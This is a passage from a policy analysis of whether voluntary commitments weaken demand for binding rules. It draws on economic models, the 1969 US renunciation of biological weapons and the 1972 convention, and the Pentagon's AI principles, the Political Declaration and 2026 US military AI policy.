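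At least two factors could plausibly reconcile Dana and Nadler's result with that of Malhotra and colleagues. The first is how many companies participate. If a single company changes its practice, a law is still needed for its competitors, whereas a programme that covers the whole industry seems to leave little need for a law. The second is how far the law goes beyond the voluntary commitment. Dana and Nadler asked about laws that would require the same practice the companies had adopted. A supermarket that sells only cage-free eggs has shown that the practice is affordable, and it may even want a law that imposes the same expense on its rivals. Malhotra and colleagues asked about laws that went much further than the voluntary programmes, and a company's use of recycled plastic, for example, does not show that drinks can be sold without plastic.

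This second explanation might also account for the political difference. Conservatives who worry about the burden of regulation could take a company's announcement as evidence that the burden is bearable. But this remains a guess, because none of these studies varied how close the promise was to the law while holding everything else constant.

A more basic problem is that the large negative effect among the public may not be reliable. Kim and colleagues repeated the test of an industry-wide programme and found no significant effect in their full sample. Among participants who passed a check that they had taken in the information, support fell by less than 2 points, a marginally significant result. Yet Malhotra and colleagues had repeated their own tests in March 2018, with about 2,000 people on neonicotinoids and another 2,000 on tuna, and again found substantial falls. They also showed that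 asking for people's opinions beforehand made little difference to the results, which rules out one obvious design flaw.

It isn't clear why the two teams disagree. The effect on ordinary voters is probably smaller than the original article implied and may be close to zero. The effects on activists and officials are harder to dismiss because Kim and colleagues tested only the public, but the evidence for those effects comes from one research team's surveys.

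### Just enough restraint

If voluntary programmes do reduce demand for law, companies have a reason to calculate how much restraint they need. *Self-Regulation and Social Welfare* (Maxwell, Lyon and Hackett, 2000) models this choice by treating a political campaign like a new competitor that an established firm wants to keep out of its market. Because campaigning is expensive for consumers, a firm can prevent a campaign by giving them some of what they want in advance, so that winning a law is no longer worth the expense.

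In a simplified version with invented numbers, ten identical factories pollute a river, and a law would make each of them cut its pollution by 8 units, or 80 in total. Every unit removed is worth 1 to the residents and costs a factory 1. The residents are certain to get the law if they campaign for it, but the campaign would cost them 30.

If the factories do nothing, the residents gain a net 50 by campaigning. If each factory voluntarily cuts 5 units, the law would add only another 30, which equals the cost of the campaign, so the residents would gain nothing by campaigning. The factories spend 50 instead of 80. The residents are no worse off than if they had campaigned, but the river is 30 units dirtier than it would have been under the law.

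If the law would require a total cut of *L*, and the campaign for it costs *K* and has a chance *q* of success, the factories must cut *L* − *K*/*q* to prevent the campaign.

| Cost of campaign (*K*) | Chance of success (*q*) | Voluntary cut that prevents it |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 100% | 70 |
| 30 | 100% | 50 |
| 30 | 50% | 20 |
| 30 | 25% | None needed |

Companies offer the strongest voluntary commitments when a law is cheap to campaign for and likely to pass. The sponsors of very weak principles may therefore never have expected a binding rule, which makes weak principles less likely than generous ones to have displaced a law.

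The example also suggests why full participation could matter so much. If one factory refuses to join, the voluntary cuts fall to 45 units. A law would then add 35, which exceeds the campaign's cost of 30, so the residents go ahead. All ten factories end up cutting 8 units instead of 5, so each has a reason to join if its refusal would bring on the law. But the other nine could make up the difference by cutting about 5.6 units each, which is still less than the 8 the law would require. A factory that expects them to do so will be tempted to refuse.

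Maxwell and colleagues found some support for their model in data on releases of toxic chemicals. Firms reduced their releases when membership of conservation groups grew, which the researchers took as a sign that regulation had become more likely. This is evidence that the threat of a law leads firms to restrain themselves, but it doesn't show that their restraint then prevented the law.

*Private Politics and Public Regulation* (Egorov and Harstad, 2015) adds timing to the problem. In its model, a regulator prefers that a firm restrain itself, because a law brings administrative costs, while the firm wants to delay any restraint for as long as possible. The regulator steps in only if the firm seems unlikely to restrain itself, which the firm does only if regulation seems likely. Both sides therefore wait, and at any moment the firm is just likely enough to restrain itself that the regulator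 is willing to wait a little longer.

Suppose that self-regulation is worth *s* a year to the regulator, and that a law costs *q* a year to administer and so is worth *s* − *q* (*q* here is not the probability used above). The regulator discounts the future at a rate *r*. Under the model's assumptions, waiting is as good as legislating when the firm starts to self-regulate at a yearly rate of *r*(*s* − *q*)/*q*. If *s* is 10, *q* is 2 and *r* is 5 per cent, the rate is 0.2, so the firm would take five years on average to self-regulate if the regulator never legislated. If *q* rises to 5, the rate falls to 0.05 and the average wait becomes twenty years.

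Oddly, the more expensive a law is to administer, the more likely the game is to end with one, because the firm has so little need to hurry that the regulator often moves first. The delay also cancels any benefit the regulator might have gained from avoiding administrative costs.

According to Egorov and Harstad, letting firms regulate themselves makes activists worse off if a regulator is able to act, because they wait longer for protection. If no regulator can act, it makes activists better off, because a boycott can at least win voluntary restraint. In 1995, for example, Shell gave up its plan to sink the Brent Spar oil storage platform after two months of protests, during which sales at its German petrol stations fell by as much as 40 per cent.

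The model assumes that a firm that restrains itself can never go back on it. This assumption fits AI principles badly, because a ministry or an AI company can usually rewrite its own. A regulator who knew the principles could be changed would have less reason to wait.

### From companies to states

None of these experiments covered AI or treaties. The surveys of officials and activists are more relevant than those of voters, because the people who decide whether to pursue a treaty on military AI are mainly diplomats, ministers and the staff of campaign groups. But a council member judging an American tuna company was told to suppose that the company took the voluntary steps. A foreign ministry judging a rival's army has no such assurance, and its country's security is at stake. Voluntary principles are therefore more likely to reduce demand for a treaty in the sponsoring government's legislature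 and among its allies than among its adversaries.

Full participation is rarer among states than among companies. If officials treat governments as they treated companies, a declaration that leaves out one or two major military powers should do little to weaken demand for a treaty. The effect may be even smaller than the survey figures imply, because a holdout with a large arsenal matters more than its share of the signatures. This evidence suggests that a voluntary text endorsed by all the major powers would weaken demand for a treaty more, although it would also be the most likely to restrain states.

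Full participation is easier to arrange among AI companies, since only a few develop the most capable models, and their joint commitments may be more likely to forestall a law. Researchers could test this directly by telling a random half of a group of legislators that every leading AI company had adopted a safety framework, then asking the whole group whether they would support a bill that went further.

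Public demand also does not by itself determine whether a law passes, since a legislature can pass a bill that the public barely notices or ignore one that most voters want. The connection is weaker still in a consensus forum such as the Geneva talks. Principles could help a government block a treaty there by giving it a respectable alternative to cite, even if they changed no other delegation's mind. Surveys of demand would not measure this effect.

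If the results conflict because some proposed laws differ more than others from the voluntary promises, the same principles could help one treaty and harm another. For example, if several governments promised to keep human judgement over the use of force, they would suggest that such a rule is practicable, which should make a treaty containing it easier to support. But they might also persuade some people that a complete ban on autonomous weapons is unnecessary.

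## The American renunciation of biological weapons and the 1972 convention

The Geneva Protocol of 1925 banned the use in war of poison gas and biological weapons, which are designed to spread disease, but it let countries make and store them. By 1969 the US Senate had still not approved it. In November of that year President Richard Nixon gave up the American biological arsenal without asking for anything in return. A treaty banning biological weapons opened for signature less than two and a half years later, and the Soviet Union signed it while secretly expanding its own programme.

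| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| 10 July 1969 | Britain proposes a ban on biological weapons alone |
| 19 September 1969 | The Soviet Union and its allies propose a joint ban on chemical and biological weapons |
| 25 November 1969 | Nixon renounces biological weapons and backs the British draft |
| 1969–1971 | Soviet leaders secretly decide to expand their programme |
| 30 March 1971 | The Soviet Union accepts a separate biological ban |
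| 5 August 1971 | Washington and Moscow submit identical drafts |
| 10 April 1972 | The Biological Weapons Convention opens for signature |
| 26 March 1975 | The convention enters into force |
| 1989 | A Soviet weapons scientist defects to Britain |
| 1992 | President Boris Yeltsin admits that the Soviet Union broke the convention |

### Nixon's decision

The renunciation followed a review that took more than six months, the first in over fifteen years. In his *Statement on Chemical and Biological Defense Policies and Programs* (Public Papers of the Presidents, 1969), Nixon said that biological weapons had "massive, unpredictable and potentially uncontrollable consequences" and might cause global epidemics and harm future generations. The United States would therefore renounce all biological warfare and limit its research to defence, and the Pentagon would recommend how to dispose of existing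 stocks. Nixon set no conditions about Soviet conduct, although he said American intelligence would keep watching other countries' programmes.

The secret order behind the announcement, *National Security Decision Memorandum 35* (1969), was a little looser and allowed research into "offensive aspects" of biological agents where defence required it. Any serious defensive programme probably needs some research of this kind, but an outsider who discovered it would have trouble telling whether its purpose was defensive.

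Nixon was much more cautious about giving up chemical weapons. He promised only that the United States would not be the first to use lethal or incapacitating chemicals, and he kept a stockpile for retaliation. The order exempted tear gas and herbicides. Chemical weapons seem to have been the harder question inside the government. The State Department's catalogue of the documents, *Chemical and Biological Warfare; Geneva Protocol; Biological Weapons Convention*, describes the National Security Council meeting a week before the announcement as focused on chemical warfare.

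Issues in Science and Technology's *Biological warfare* suggests two motives that Nixon did not mention. His government was under heavy criticism for using herbicides in Vietnam. American planners also feared that poorer countries would acquire biological weapons as a cheap counter to the US nuclear arsenal, so the government had an interest in implying that such weapons were not worth having. The article calls this message misleading, because secret American field trials had shown that the weapons could kill on a large scale.

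Yet officials also played down the weapons' value in private. In a 1971 memorandum to Nixon, national security adviser Henry Kissinger wrote that the weapons had "questionable utility". The trials don't necessarily contradict this. A weapon can be very deadly and still add little to the forces of a country that already has nuclear weapons, especially if nobody can control where an epidemic spreads.

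### From the British draft to the convention

A binding proposal was already on the table, but it had little support. In *Remarks Announcing Decisions on Chemical and Biological Defense Policies and Programs* (1969), Nixon said that only Canada had so far backed the British draft. (Nixon dated the draft 26 August rather than 10 July, probably because he was referring to a revised text.)

The main dispute was whether to ban chemical weapons at the same time. According to the State Department's official history of the convention, Soviet diplomats warned that a separate biological ban might intensify the chemical arms race. The Americans replied that many states kept chemical weapons to deter chemical attacks and would not give them up without reliable assurance that others had done the same. They thought an easier agreement on biological weapons should not have to wait for one on chemical weapons.

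After Nixon's announcement, Canada, Sweden and Britain declared that they had no biological weapons and did not intend to make any, but treaty negotiations remained deadlocked throughout 1970. According to the State Department's history, governments generally recognised that unilateral acts could not replace a binding commitment. If so, the renunciations did little to reduce demand for a treaty.

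The Soviet Union changed its position on 30 March 1971, when it submitted a draft that covered only biological weapons and toxins. Michael Guhin of the National Security Council staff told Kissinger the same day that Moscow apparently assumed the United States would soon ratify the Geneva Protocol. The Soviet ambassador had earlier hinted that such a shift would be possible once the United States ratified the protocol. Nixon had promised to seek ratification when he announced the renunciation of biological weapons, so Moscow may have been responding to that promise more than to the American disarmament. The Senate did not approve the protocol until December 1974, when it also approved the new convention.

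After the Soviet Union changed its position, the two superpowers agreed on a text in only about four months. The UN General Assembly commended it by 110 votes to none in December 1971. France abstained, partly because it thought the international controls were inadequate, and China later called the convention a "sham".

### Did the renunciation cause the treaty?

American officials linked the renunciation to the convention. The State Department's historians write that the announcement was supposed to lead to a UN convention. In his memorandum, Kissinger supported the negotiations partly because they would bind other countries to a policy the United States had already adopted. Because the United States had given up its own weapons, it had almost nothing left to concede and would gain from any other country's acceptance of the ban.

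But the low value that Washington put on biological weapons could explain both the renunciation and the treaty, because a government can easily give up or ban a weapon it doubts is useful. Chemical weapons provide a rough comparison, since Nixon dealt with them in the same announcement and the same diplomats discussed them in the same forum. The American armed forces wanted to keep a chemical stockpile, so Nixon made a much narrower promise. The 1972 convention only committed its parties to continue negotiating on chemical weapons, and the treaty that banned them did not enter into force until 1997.

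The effect of the renunciation is also hard to separate from that of Nixon's support for the British draft, since he announced them together. The support probably mattered more to the negotiations. It gave a superpower's backing to a proposal that had one declared backer in November 1969, and Nixon could in principle have offered it while keeping his stockpile until other countries signed. Disarming first made the American position more persuasive, but how much more is unknown.

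The renunciation therefore probably helped lead to the convention, though less than the order of events suggests. The United States backed a specific binding text when it renounced the weapons, and went on to negotiate the treaty.

### What made the promise believable

The most convincing part of the American promise was the destruction of the stocks between 1970 and 1972, which American and foreign journalists watched. The government also began to convert weapons laboratories for cancer research. In February 1970 Nixon extended the ban to toxins, poisons that living organisms produce. When President Gerald Ford signed the ratification documents in January 1975, he could say that the United States had already destroyed its entire stockpile, according to the State Department's *Editorial Note*.

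Destroying weapons is a loss that cannot be recovered, and the loss is greater for a government that wants to use them. A later president could have quickly reversed Nixon's order, but rebuilding the arsenal would have taken far longer and been difficult to hide from Congress.

Other parts of the promise were weaker. Nixon acted on his own authority, so until ratification no treaty obliged his successors to keep the policy. Nobody outside the government could check that the remaining research was defensive. If the weapons really were of doubtful use, giving them up revealed little about how the United States would treat a weapon it valued. The National Security Archive, a research group that publishes declassified documents, finds it remarkable that neither Nixon nor Kissinger mentioned the decision in his memoirs. Perhaps neither considered it much of a sacrifice.

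The public destruction also could not prove that no other weapons existed. A government that planned a better, secret programme might willingly have destroyed its old arsenal in front of reporters.

### How Moscow read it

Many Soviet weapons scientists heard this explanation. Zilinskas (2016), in *The Soviet Biological Weapons Program and Its Legacy in Today's Russia*, draws on interviews he and Milton Leitenberg held with former workers at secret Soviet laboratories. All of them had attended briefings where the KGB, the Soviet security service, told them that the United States was still developing biological weapons and that the Soviet Union had to do the same. In one version, the American government had closed its military laboratories but moved the work to universities and private companies, a claim that films of closed laboratories could not disprove.

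In August 1972 the Soviet health minister, Boris Petrovsky, led a visit to the former American weapons facilities and complained that it was superficial. A journalist from *Science* who attended the press conference afterwards wondered whether the visitors suspected that offensive research was continuing.

The United States had encouraged this suspicion. *The Biological Weapons Program of the Soviet Union* describes an operation in which the FBI and the US Army had fed Soviet intelligence false information about American chemical and biological research since 1965. After Nixon's announcement, they used a double agent to send messages claiming that a covert offensive programme was still running. The National Security Council and the CIA learned of this only in early 1971, and the messages stopped by the middle of that year. Garthoff (2000) asked in *Polyakov's Run* whether American intelligence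 had been a little too clever.

Ordinary American publications may have added to the confusion. In 1970 a US Army journal for senior officers published an article about possible future biological weapons. Zilinskas suspects that Soviet officers took it for official policy, because a similar article in a Soviet journal would almost always have meant that the government approved of the idea.

*Book details soviet plans for germ warfare* (Bangor Daily News, 2012) quotes Leitenberg and Zilinskas, who think a false belief that the United States was increasing its production of an anthrax weapon may have led to the massive expansion of the Soviet anthrax programme. This is possible, since the false messages overlapped with the years in which Soviet leaders were making their decision. But the official documents on that decision remain classified, and the scientists who gave interviews did not have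 the clearance to know how their leaders reached it. The briefings show only what the KGB told its staff, perhaps to motivate them. Zilinskas believes that the heads of Soviet intelligence had enough raw information to know that the Americans had given up their programme, whatever they passed on to others. Petrovsky's visit came too late to have influenced the original decision.

The programme also had plenty of other support. It dated from 1928, and the armed forces were eager to match any new Western technology. Soviet generals feared war with China as well as with the United States. Yuri Ovchinnikov, a leading biochemist who advised the Politburo, wanted money to modernise Soviet biology and saw that weapons were the way to get it. According to a story that may be apocryphal, he said that nobody in the Central Committee would support ten new drugs, but that one weapon would win full support.

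Some Soviet defence officials doubted that biological weapons were worth having alongside nuclear ones, and Zilinskas thinks Nixon's decision may have strengthened their case. Yefim Smirnov, the general in charge of the programme, probably answered that the Americans were lying. If this reconstruction is right, the renunciation briefly helped the officials who favoured restraint, until their opponents found a way to dismiss it. Distrust of the Americans made it easier to justify expanding the programme, but it would quite likely have grown anyway.

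### A treaty without inspectors

Neither the British nor the Soviet draft provided for on-site verification. Kissinger explained in a memorandum that inspections would work only if they were extraordinarily intrusive for both the United States and the Soviet Union. All the American agencies therefore considered a complaint procedure the only attainable system, and an adequate one for weapons of such doubtful value. This reasoning was based on the assumption that other governments also thought the weapons nearly useless, but at about the same time the Soviet government was deciding that they were very valuable.

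Under Article VI of the convention, a state that suspects a violation can complain to the UN Security Council. The complaint should include all possible evidence, which is difficult to collect about a secret laboratory in another country. Every party must cooperate with any investigation the Council starts, but the Soviet Union, as a permanent member, could veto such an investigation.

The convention's central rule is also open to interpretation. Article I bans biological agents "of types and in quantities that have no justification" for protective or other peaceful purposes, so the same material can be legal in a vaccine institute and illegal in a weapons plant. The convention rates high on obligation, moderate on precision and very low on delegation on the scales Abbott and colleagues used.

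The Soviet Union stood to gain from signing and risked little. It wanted better relations with Washington, and the State Department's *Transcript of Telephone Conversation* shows that in early 1972 the Soviet ambassador, Anatoly Dobrynin, pressed Kissinger to say whether Nixon would attend the signing ceremony. Brezhnev reportedly told the Politburo in 1971 that the country needed Western credits and technology for a while, but would continue its "massive military programs". The risk of exposure was small. The first defector from the Soviet biological weapons programme left in 1989, seventeen years after the signing, and defectors like him exposed the violation without any help from the convention's own procedures.

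The treaty did make cheating somewhat harder and less useful. Zilinskas writes that the Soviet biological programme was even more secret than the nuclear one because it was about to become illegal. The Soviet Union also lost part of the weapons' military value, because weapons that a government must deny having cannot deter anyone. These drawbacks were not enough to stop the Soviet Union from cheating.

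Moscow continued to conceal the programme after it was exposed. History News Network's *Cracking open the Soviet biological weapons system, 1990* (2010) summarises Soviet documents from 1990 which show that the leadership debated how to maintain the cover-up while it rebuffed American and British protests. After Yeltsin's admission in 1992, Russia promised to let the two Western governments visit its biological facilities. But the military institutes stayed closed, and after Vladimir Putin took office in 1999 Russia again denied that there had ever been an offensive programme.

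The parties have tried to strengthen the convention by agreeing in 1986 to exchange data and by setting up a group in 1994 to draft proposals for a legally binding instrument. The treaty still has no formal process for inspections. In *Governing dual-use technologies*, Wasil, Barnett and colleagues (2024) conclude from the Soviet violation that any international agreement on AI will probably need effective verification. The United States had destroyed its own stockpile in the early 1970s, before any treaty required it to, but Wasil and colleagues note that it later rejected one proposed method of verifying the ban because it feared that inspectors would expose proprietary information.

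## The Pentagon's AI principles and the American Political Declaration

The US Defense Department has published rules on autonomous weapons and AI since 2012. They set out how the department should design, test and approve such weapons, but unlike Nixon's 1969 renunciation of biological weapons, they do not rule out any class of weapon. In 2023 the State Department turned much of their content into a declaration for other governments to endorse.

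| Instrument | Whom it covers | Main requirements | Who can waive or change it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Directive 3000.09 (2012, revised 2023) | The Defense Department | Human judgement over the use of force, realistic testing, senior review of some autonomous weapons | The deputy secretary can waive the senior review, and the department can rewrite the directive |
| AI ethical principles (2020) | The Defense Department | AI that is responsible, equitable, traceable, reliable and governable | The secretary of defense can replace them |
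| Political Declaration (February 2023, revised November 2023) | Governments that endorse it | Ten measures, including legal review, testing and training | Each government decides for itself |

### What Directive 3000.09 requires

The Department of Defense issued its directive on autonomous weapons in November 2012, more than a year before governments began informal UN meetings on the subject, so there were no treaty talks for it to displace. The current version, *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), does not apply to cyber weapons, unarmed vehicles or mines. It also does not bind the CIA, which, as Harvard Law School's International Human Rights Clinic pointed out, has played an active part in American drone strikes abroad.

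The under secretary for policy and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff must approve an autonomous weapon before formal development starts and again before the armed forces field it. The under secretary for research must also approve it the first time, and the under secretary for acquisition the second. Among other things, they check that the weapon will complete its attacks within the time and area the commander intended, or else stop or ask an operator for instructions. They also check the test plans or results and the legal review. The weapon needs a new review if the department later changes its algorithms or targets substantially.

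Many weapons are exempt from this review, including semi-autonomous weapons, which attack only targets that an operator has selected, and operator-supervised weapons that defend bases, ships or vehicles against incoming fire. The deputy secretary of defense can also waive the review in cases of "urgent military need", though the waiver does not cover the directive's separate testing rules or the law of war. Urgent need is most likely to arise in wartime, when completing the review would require the greatest sacrifice and so be the strongest evidence of American restraint.

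Breaking Defense (2023) quoted Michael Horowitz, the official in charge of the 2023 revision, as saying that it was "not a major policy change" and that the directive "does not prohibit the development of any particular weapon system". Michael Klare of the Arms Control Association told Breaking Defense he thought the clearer procedure was meant to give commanders and project managers a green light.

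Most of the directive concerns quality control. The United States has its own reasons to want weapons that work and don't attack the wrong people, so a rival can readily believe that it intends to test them. For the same reason, the rival can learn little from the testing rules about whether the United States would hold back a weapon that works.

### "Appropriate levels of human judgment"

The directive's best-known rule is that the people who command and operate a weapon must be able to "exercise appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". The rule does not require a human to approve each attack. Autonomous weapons by definition select their own targets, so requiring a human to approve every target would ban the weapons that the directive regulates.

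Suppose a commander sends drones to search a stretch of desert for two hours and destroy any enemy tank of a certain model. Under the directive, a model of tank is a general class of target, so the drones count as autonomous. The commander has used judgement about the place, time and kind of target, but nobody approves the attack on each tank. The reviewers could still approve the drones if they thought that level of judgement appropriate. If an operator instead picked out a particular formation of tanks, the drones would count as semi-autonomous and would not need the senior review.

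There is a case for a flexible standard. Requiring approval may be sensible for a drone hunting vehicles near a town, but it would make a ship's gun useless when there are only seconds to stop an incoming missile. However, the department alone decides what is appropriate. Human Rights Watch (2023) complained that the revision missed an opportunity to clarify ambiguities in the 2012 text, including this phrase.

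### From principles to a declaration

The first Trump administration adopted the Pentagon's five AI ethical principles in February 2020. They apply to all of the department's AI, including systems unrelated to weapons, and the 2023 directive repeats them in full. The *Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy* offers other governments very similar rules.

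| Principle (2020) | What it asks of the department | Closest measures in the Declaration (November 2023) |
|---|---|---|
| Responsible | Staff use appropriate judgement and care, and remain responsible for AI | Staff use appropriate care (E) |
| Equitable | Deliberate steps to minimise unintended bias | Proactive steps to minimise unintended bias (D) |
| Traceable | Staff understand the technology and can audit its methods and data | A state's own defence staff can audit methods, data and documentation (F) |
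| Reliable | Well-defined uses, with testing over the system's whole life | Well-defined uses (H) and testing over the system's whole life (I) |
| Governable | Ability to detect unintended consequences and switch systems off | Safeguards such as the ability to switch systems off (J) |

Under the other measures, governments are asked to have their armed forces adopt the principles (A), to take steps such as legal reviews (B), to have senior officials oversee high-consequence systems (C), and to train the people who use or approve AI (G). The training is partly meant to counter automation bias, the tendency to trust a machine too readily.

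*The Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy* (Steene and Jenks, 2023) comments on each clause of the Declaration, which Shawn Steene, a Pentagon adviser, had helped to develop. Steene and Jenks explain that the Declaration covers far more than weapons, from intelligence analysis to payroll and promotions. They add that its audit measure gives outsiders no right to examine anything and that it creates no new obligations under international law. Endorsers promise to release "appropriate information" about what they have done, and each decides how much to release. On the scales used by Abbott and colleagues, the Declaration is low on obligation and delegation and fairly low on precision.

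### The two versions of the Declaration

The United States launched the Declaration on 16 February 2023 at the first REAIM summit on military AI, in The Hague. *The United States Unveils Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use* (2023), a note published that October for the American Society of International Law, reported that no endorsing states had yet been announced. The revised version did much better. Vice President Kamala Harris announced 32 endorsements on 1 November, and CNAS's *The Next Step in Military AI Multilateralism* (2024) put the total at more than 50 by the following March. (CNAS is a Washington think tank that works on defence policy.)

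The February text listed twelve "best practices", and the November text listed ten "measures". Some changes were very small. For example, the examples of what AI does ended with "taking action" in February and "generating recommendations" in November.

The February text also called for human control over nuclear weapons, but the November text dropped that clause. It came closest to limiting what armed forces may do with AI, rather than how carefully they do it. The removal is puzzling because most of the endorsers have no nuclear weapons and would have given up nothing by accepting the clause. One guess is that a nuclear-armed ally disliked the wording, and another is that American officials wanted to avoid an argument that might have put off other governments. CNAS welcomed the Declaration as a whole and urged Washington to seek agreement on the nuclear norms again.

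### Did it divert support from a treaty?

Supporters see the Declaration as a way to spread good practice. A government that had never thought about testing military AI now has a list of things to do and a group of more experienced governments to learn from. Steene and Jenks call it only a first step. The Declaration's breadth is an advantage over a treaty on autonomous weapons, which might not cover a program that recommends targets to a human who approves them too quickly.

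An official of the campaign group Stop Killer Robots called the Declaration "an attempt to radically undermine" the effort to establish a treaty. The official was judging American aims, since no other government had yet endorsed the text.

The timing gives the critics some support, because a binding proposal already had many sponsors when the Declaration appeared. Austria, Brazil and Chile had proposed treaty negotiations in 2018, and by 2023 a clear majority of states in the Geneva talks favoured a binding agreement. A week after the Declaration's launch, Latin American and Caribbean governments met in Costa Rica and called for one too. CNAS, although sympathetic to the Declaration, described it as an American attempt to "set the tone" ahead of further UN discussions of autonomous weapons.

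However, the United States already opposed a treaty by 2019, and in 2021 it proposed a non-binding code of conduct in Geneva. This opposition explains why it later preferred a declaration. Because the Geneva talks decide by consensus, the United States could have blocked a treaty there without offering an alternative. The Declaration could have done more harm to the prospects for a treaty outside Geneva. Some treaty supporters wanted to move the negotiations to a separate conference or to the UN General Assembly, where Washington has no veto, and a respectable alternative might have persuaded hesitant governments not to follow them.

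American officials did not describe the Declaration as a way to stop a treaty, and its text commits endorsers to promote the measures elsewhere "without prejudice to ongoing discussions on related subjects in other fora". But in an American fact sheet, which Steene and Jenks quote, one stated goal is to preserve "States' ability to responsibly develop and use AI in the military domain", which a treaty might well restrict.

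The list of endorsers weakens both cases. More than half of those that CNAS counted are European. NATO had adopted principles much like the Pentagon's in 2021, so its members had already accepted most of what the Declaration contains. Many governments must also review the legality of new weapons under a 1977 protocol to the Geneva Conventions. The supporters' argument is therefore strongest for endorsers outside NATO, such as Libya, Singapore and the Dominican Republic. An endorsement alone does not show whether these countries went on to test their systems and train their staff.

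The critics would need to identify governments that the Declaration drew away from a treaty. Britain, Japan and Australia don't qualify, because they had joined American proposals in Geneva before they endorsed it. The Dominican Republic is a more useful example because it endorsed the Declaration after hosting a summit of Spanish- and Portuguese-speaking countries in March 2023. The leaders at that summit issued a statement on autonomous weapons, which the American Society of International Law's note lists among the calls for a binding agreement. This shows that a government can support both, although one small country's choice is weak evidence of how the others weighed them.

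China and Russia never endorsed the Declaration. If diplomats respond to partial participation as the officials in Malhotra and colleagues' survey did, the two countries' absence should have limited any effect the Declaration had on demand for a treaty.

The United States probably meant the Declaration as an alternative to a treaty, but there is little sign that it made one much less likely. Supporters' claim that the Declaration improved the conduct of other armed forces also lacks evidence so far.

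### American policy in 2026

The second Trump administration has changed American policy a good deal without formally withdrawing the principles. In January 2026 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth issued an AI strategy for the Department of War (2026), the administration's name for the Defense Department. The strategy calls for an "AI-first" force and says that "the risks of not moving fast enough outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment". It also says that suppliers should be able to deliver their latest models within 30 days of public release.

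The strategy's paragraph on "responsible AI" is headed "Out with Utopian Idealism, In with Hard-Nosed Realism". It rejects models with ideological "tuning" and tells the department to use models whose suppliers don't restrict lawful military applications. Contracts for AI services must permit "any lawful use", a requirement that led to a dispute with the AI company Anthropic. None of this expressly contradicts the 2020 principles, which the strategy never mentions, but the strategy orders officials to bring all existing AI guidance into line with the new approach.

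The strategy also creates a "Barrier Removal Board" that meets monthly and can waive any requirement not set by statute. Directive 3000.09 is not a statute, so on a literal reading the board could waive the directive's senior review of an autonomous weapon without showing urgent military need. The strategy doesn't mention the directive, though, and it is not known whether the board has ever used its power this way.

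On 5 June 2026 President Trump signed *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11*, which replaced an earlier presidential memorandum on AI and national security and gave the Pentagon 90 days to update Directive 3000.09. Its requirement that AI be "reliable, robust, steerable, and controllable" overlaps with the 2020 principles on reliable and governable systems, and it still calls for rigorous testing.

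The department must now review the directive every year. It had never been on a fixed revision cycle before, according to CSIS's *Defining Autonomy*. Annual review suits a fast-changing technology, but it also means a rival can't count on any particular rule for more than a year. Even the definitions are in dispute. Tan (2026), in *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul*, favours updating them over replacing them.

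The 90 days ended on 3 September. By early December there was no public report of a new directive, so the January 2023 version appears to remain in force. The 2020 principles also remain in effect, both separately and as part of the directive.

The Pentagon seems to be putting its AI principles into practice slowly. *Pentagon Pushes Battlefield AI While Oversight Plan Falls Behind Its Own Targets* (Bureaucracy Times, 2026) reported on an audit by the Government Accountability Office, which investigates federal agencies for Congress. According to the article, the AI oversight office was 70 per cent understaffed and the department had not finished nearly half of its plan for responsible AI. The department is also preparing to use autonomous weapons on a larger scale. *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command* (Vincent, 2026) reported in December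 on the schedule for a new command that Hegseth had proposed that autumn.

The Declaration's status is the least clear. The United States planned regular meetings of the endorsing governments from early 2024, but it is uncertain whether they still take place. Neither the January strategy nor the June memorandum mentions the Declaration. Governments don't have to renew their endorsements, so it could formally remain in place for years without anyone working on it.

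### Congress and the next administration

The strongest attempt to make the American principles last has come from Congress. On 10 June 2026 the Senate Armed Services Committee finished a draft of the annual defence bill that would turn parts of Directive 3000.09 into law. According to the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (2026), the bill would require "appropriate levels of human judgment" and write the existing review process into statute. It would also require that operators be able to supervise and stop a weapon, that the weapon record how it selected targets, and that the department keep a register of failures and near misses.

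The bill would also bar AI from any decision to launch or detonate a nuclear weapon. This ban resembles a clause removed from the Declaration in 2023, but it would be legally binding, and only on the United States. It would not stop the military from using AI to choose nuclear targets, which a separate bill by Senator Kirsten Gillibrand would prohibit.

The committee's Republican majority accepted these provisions, which came largely from a Democratic bill. The committee did not oppose autonomous weapons, and it urged the Pentagon to "maximize uses" of the new technologies. NOTUS's *The U.S. Military's AI Policy Is Up For Debate* found that the bill still did not specify what human judgement would involve. The Pentagon's independent testing office would have to check that the weapons work as expected, yet the department's budget request would cut that office's funding by two-thirds. In late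 October, the Center for American Progress' *Congress Should Put Commonsense Guardrails on Military Use of AI* still urged Congress to include strong rules in the final bill.

Here, voluntary principles have supplied the text for a binding rule. The drafters took the directive's central phrase and review process and tried to make both harder to abandon. The directive could therefore help lead to an American law, even though it has not led to a treaty.

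The Department of Defense's *DoDD 3000.09* (2012) has survived three changes of president. The first Trump administration made a minor amendment in 2017, and the phrase about human judgement has stayed in every version so far. The directive has probably lasted partly because it requires so little. A government that wants to move faster can decide that less judgement is now appropriate without changing the wording. The directive's survival may therefore be weak evidence that unilateral principles can last.

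A reinterpretation of the principles is harder for a rival to detect than a repeal. In January 2026, Hegseth changed the department's priorities in a six-page memorandum but left the 2020 principles in place. If Washington had publicly renounced them, allies and members of Congress would have had a specific decision to criticise. The United States also didn't have to notify any foreign government, as it normally would when leaving a treaty. Outsiders can't easily identify a breach, so a broken promise may go unpunished.

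A statute would be somewhat better protected. The Barrier Removal Board could not waive it, and a later president could not repeal it without Congress. Foreign governments still could not enforce it, and Congress could change it without consulting them, though they would at least be able to see the change.

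## The Geneva talks on autonomous weapons

Critics accuse Washington of undermining a treaty that governments have been discussing in Geneva since 2014. The talks take place under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW). Its parties began with informal meetings, then agreed on a list of principles and later a longer text, but they have never agreed to negotiate a binding instrument on autonomous weapons. In November 2026 they put off the question of legal force until 2028.

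### How consensus favours voluntary texts

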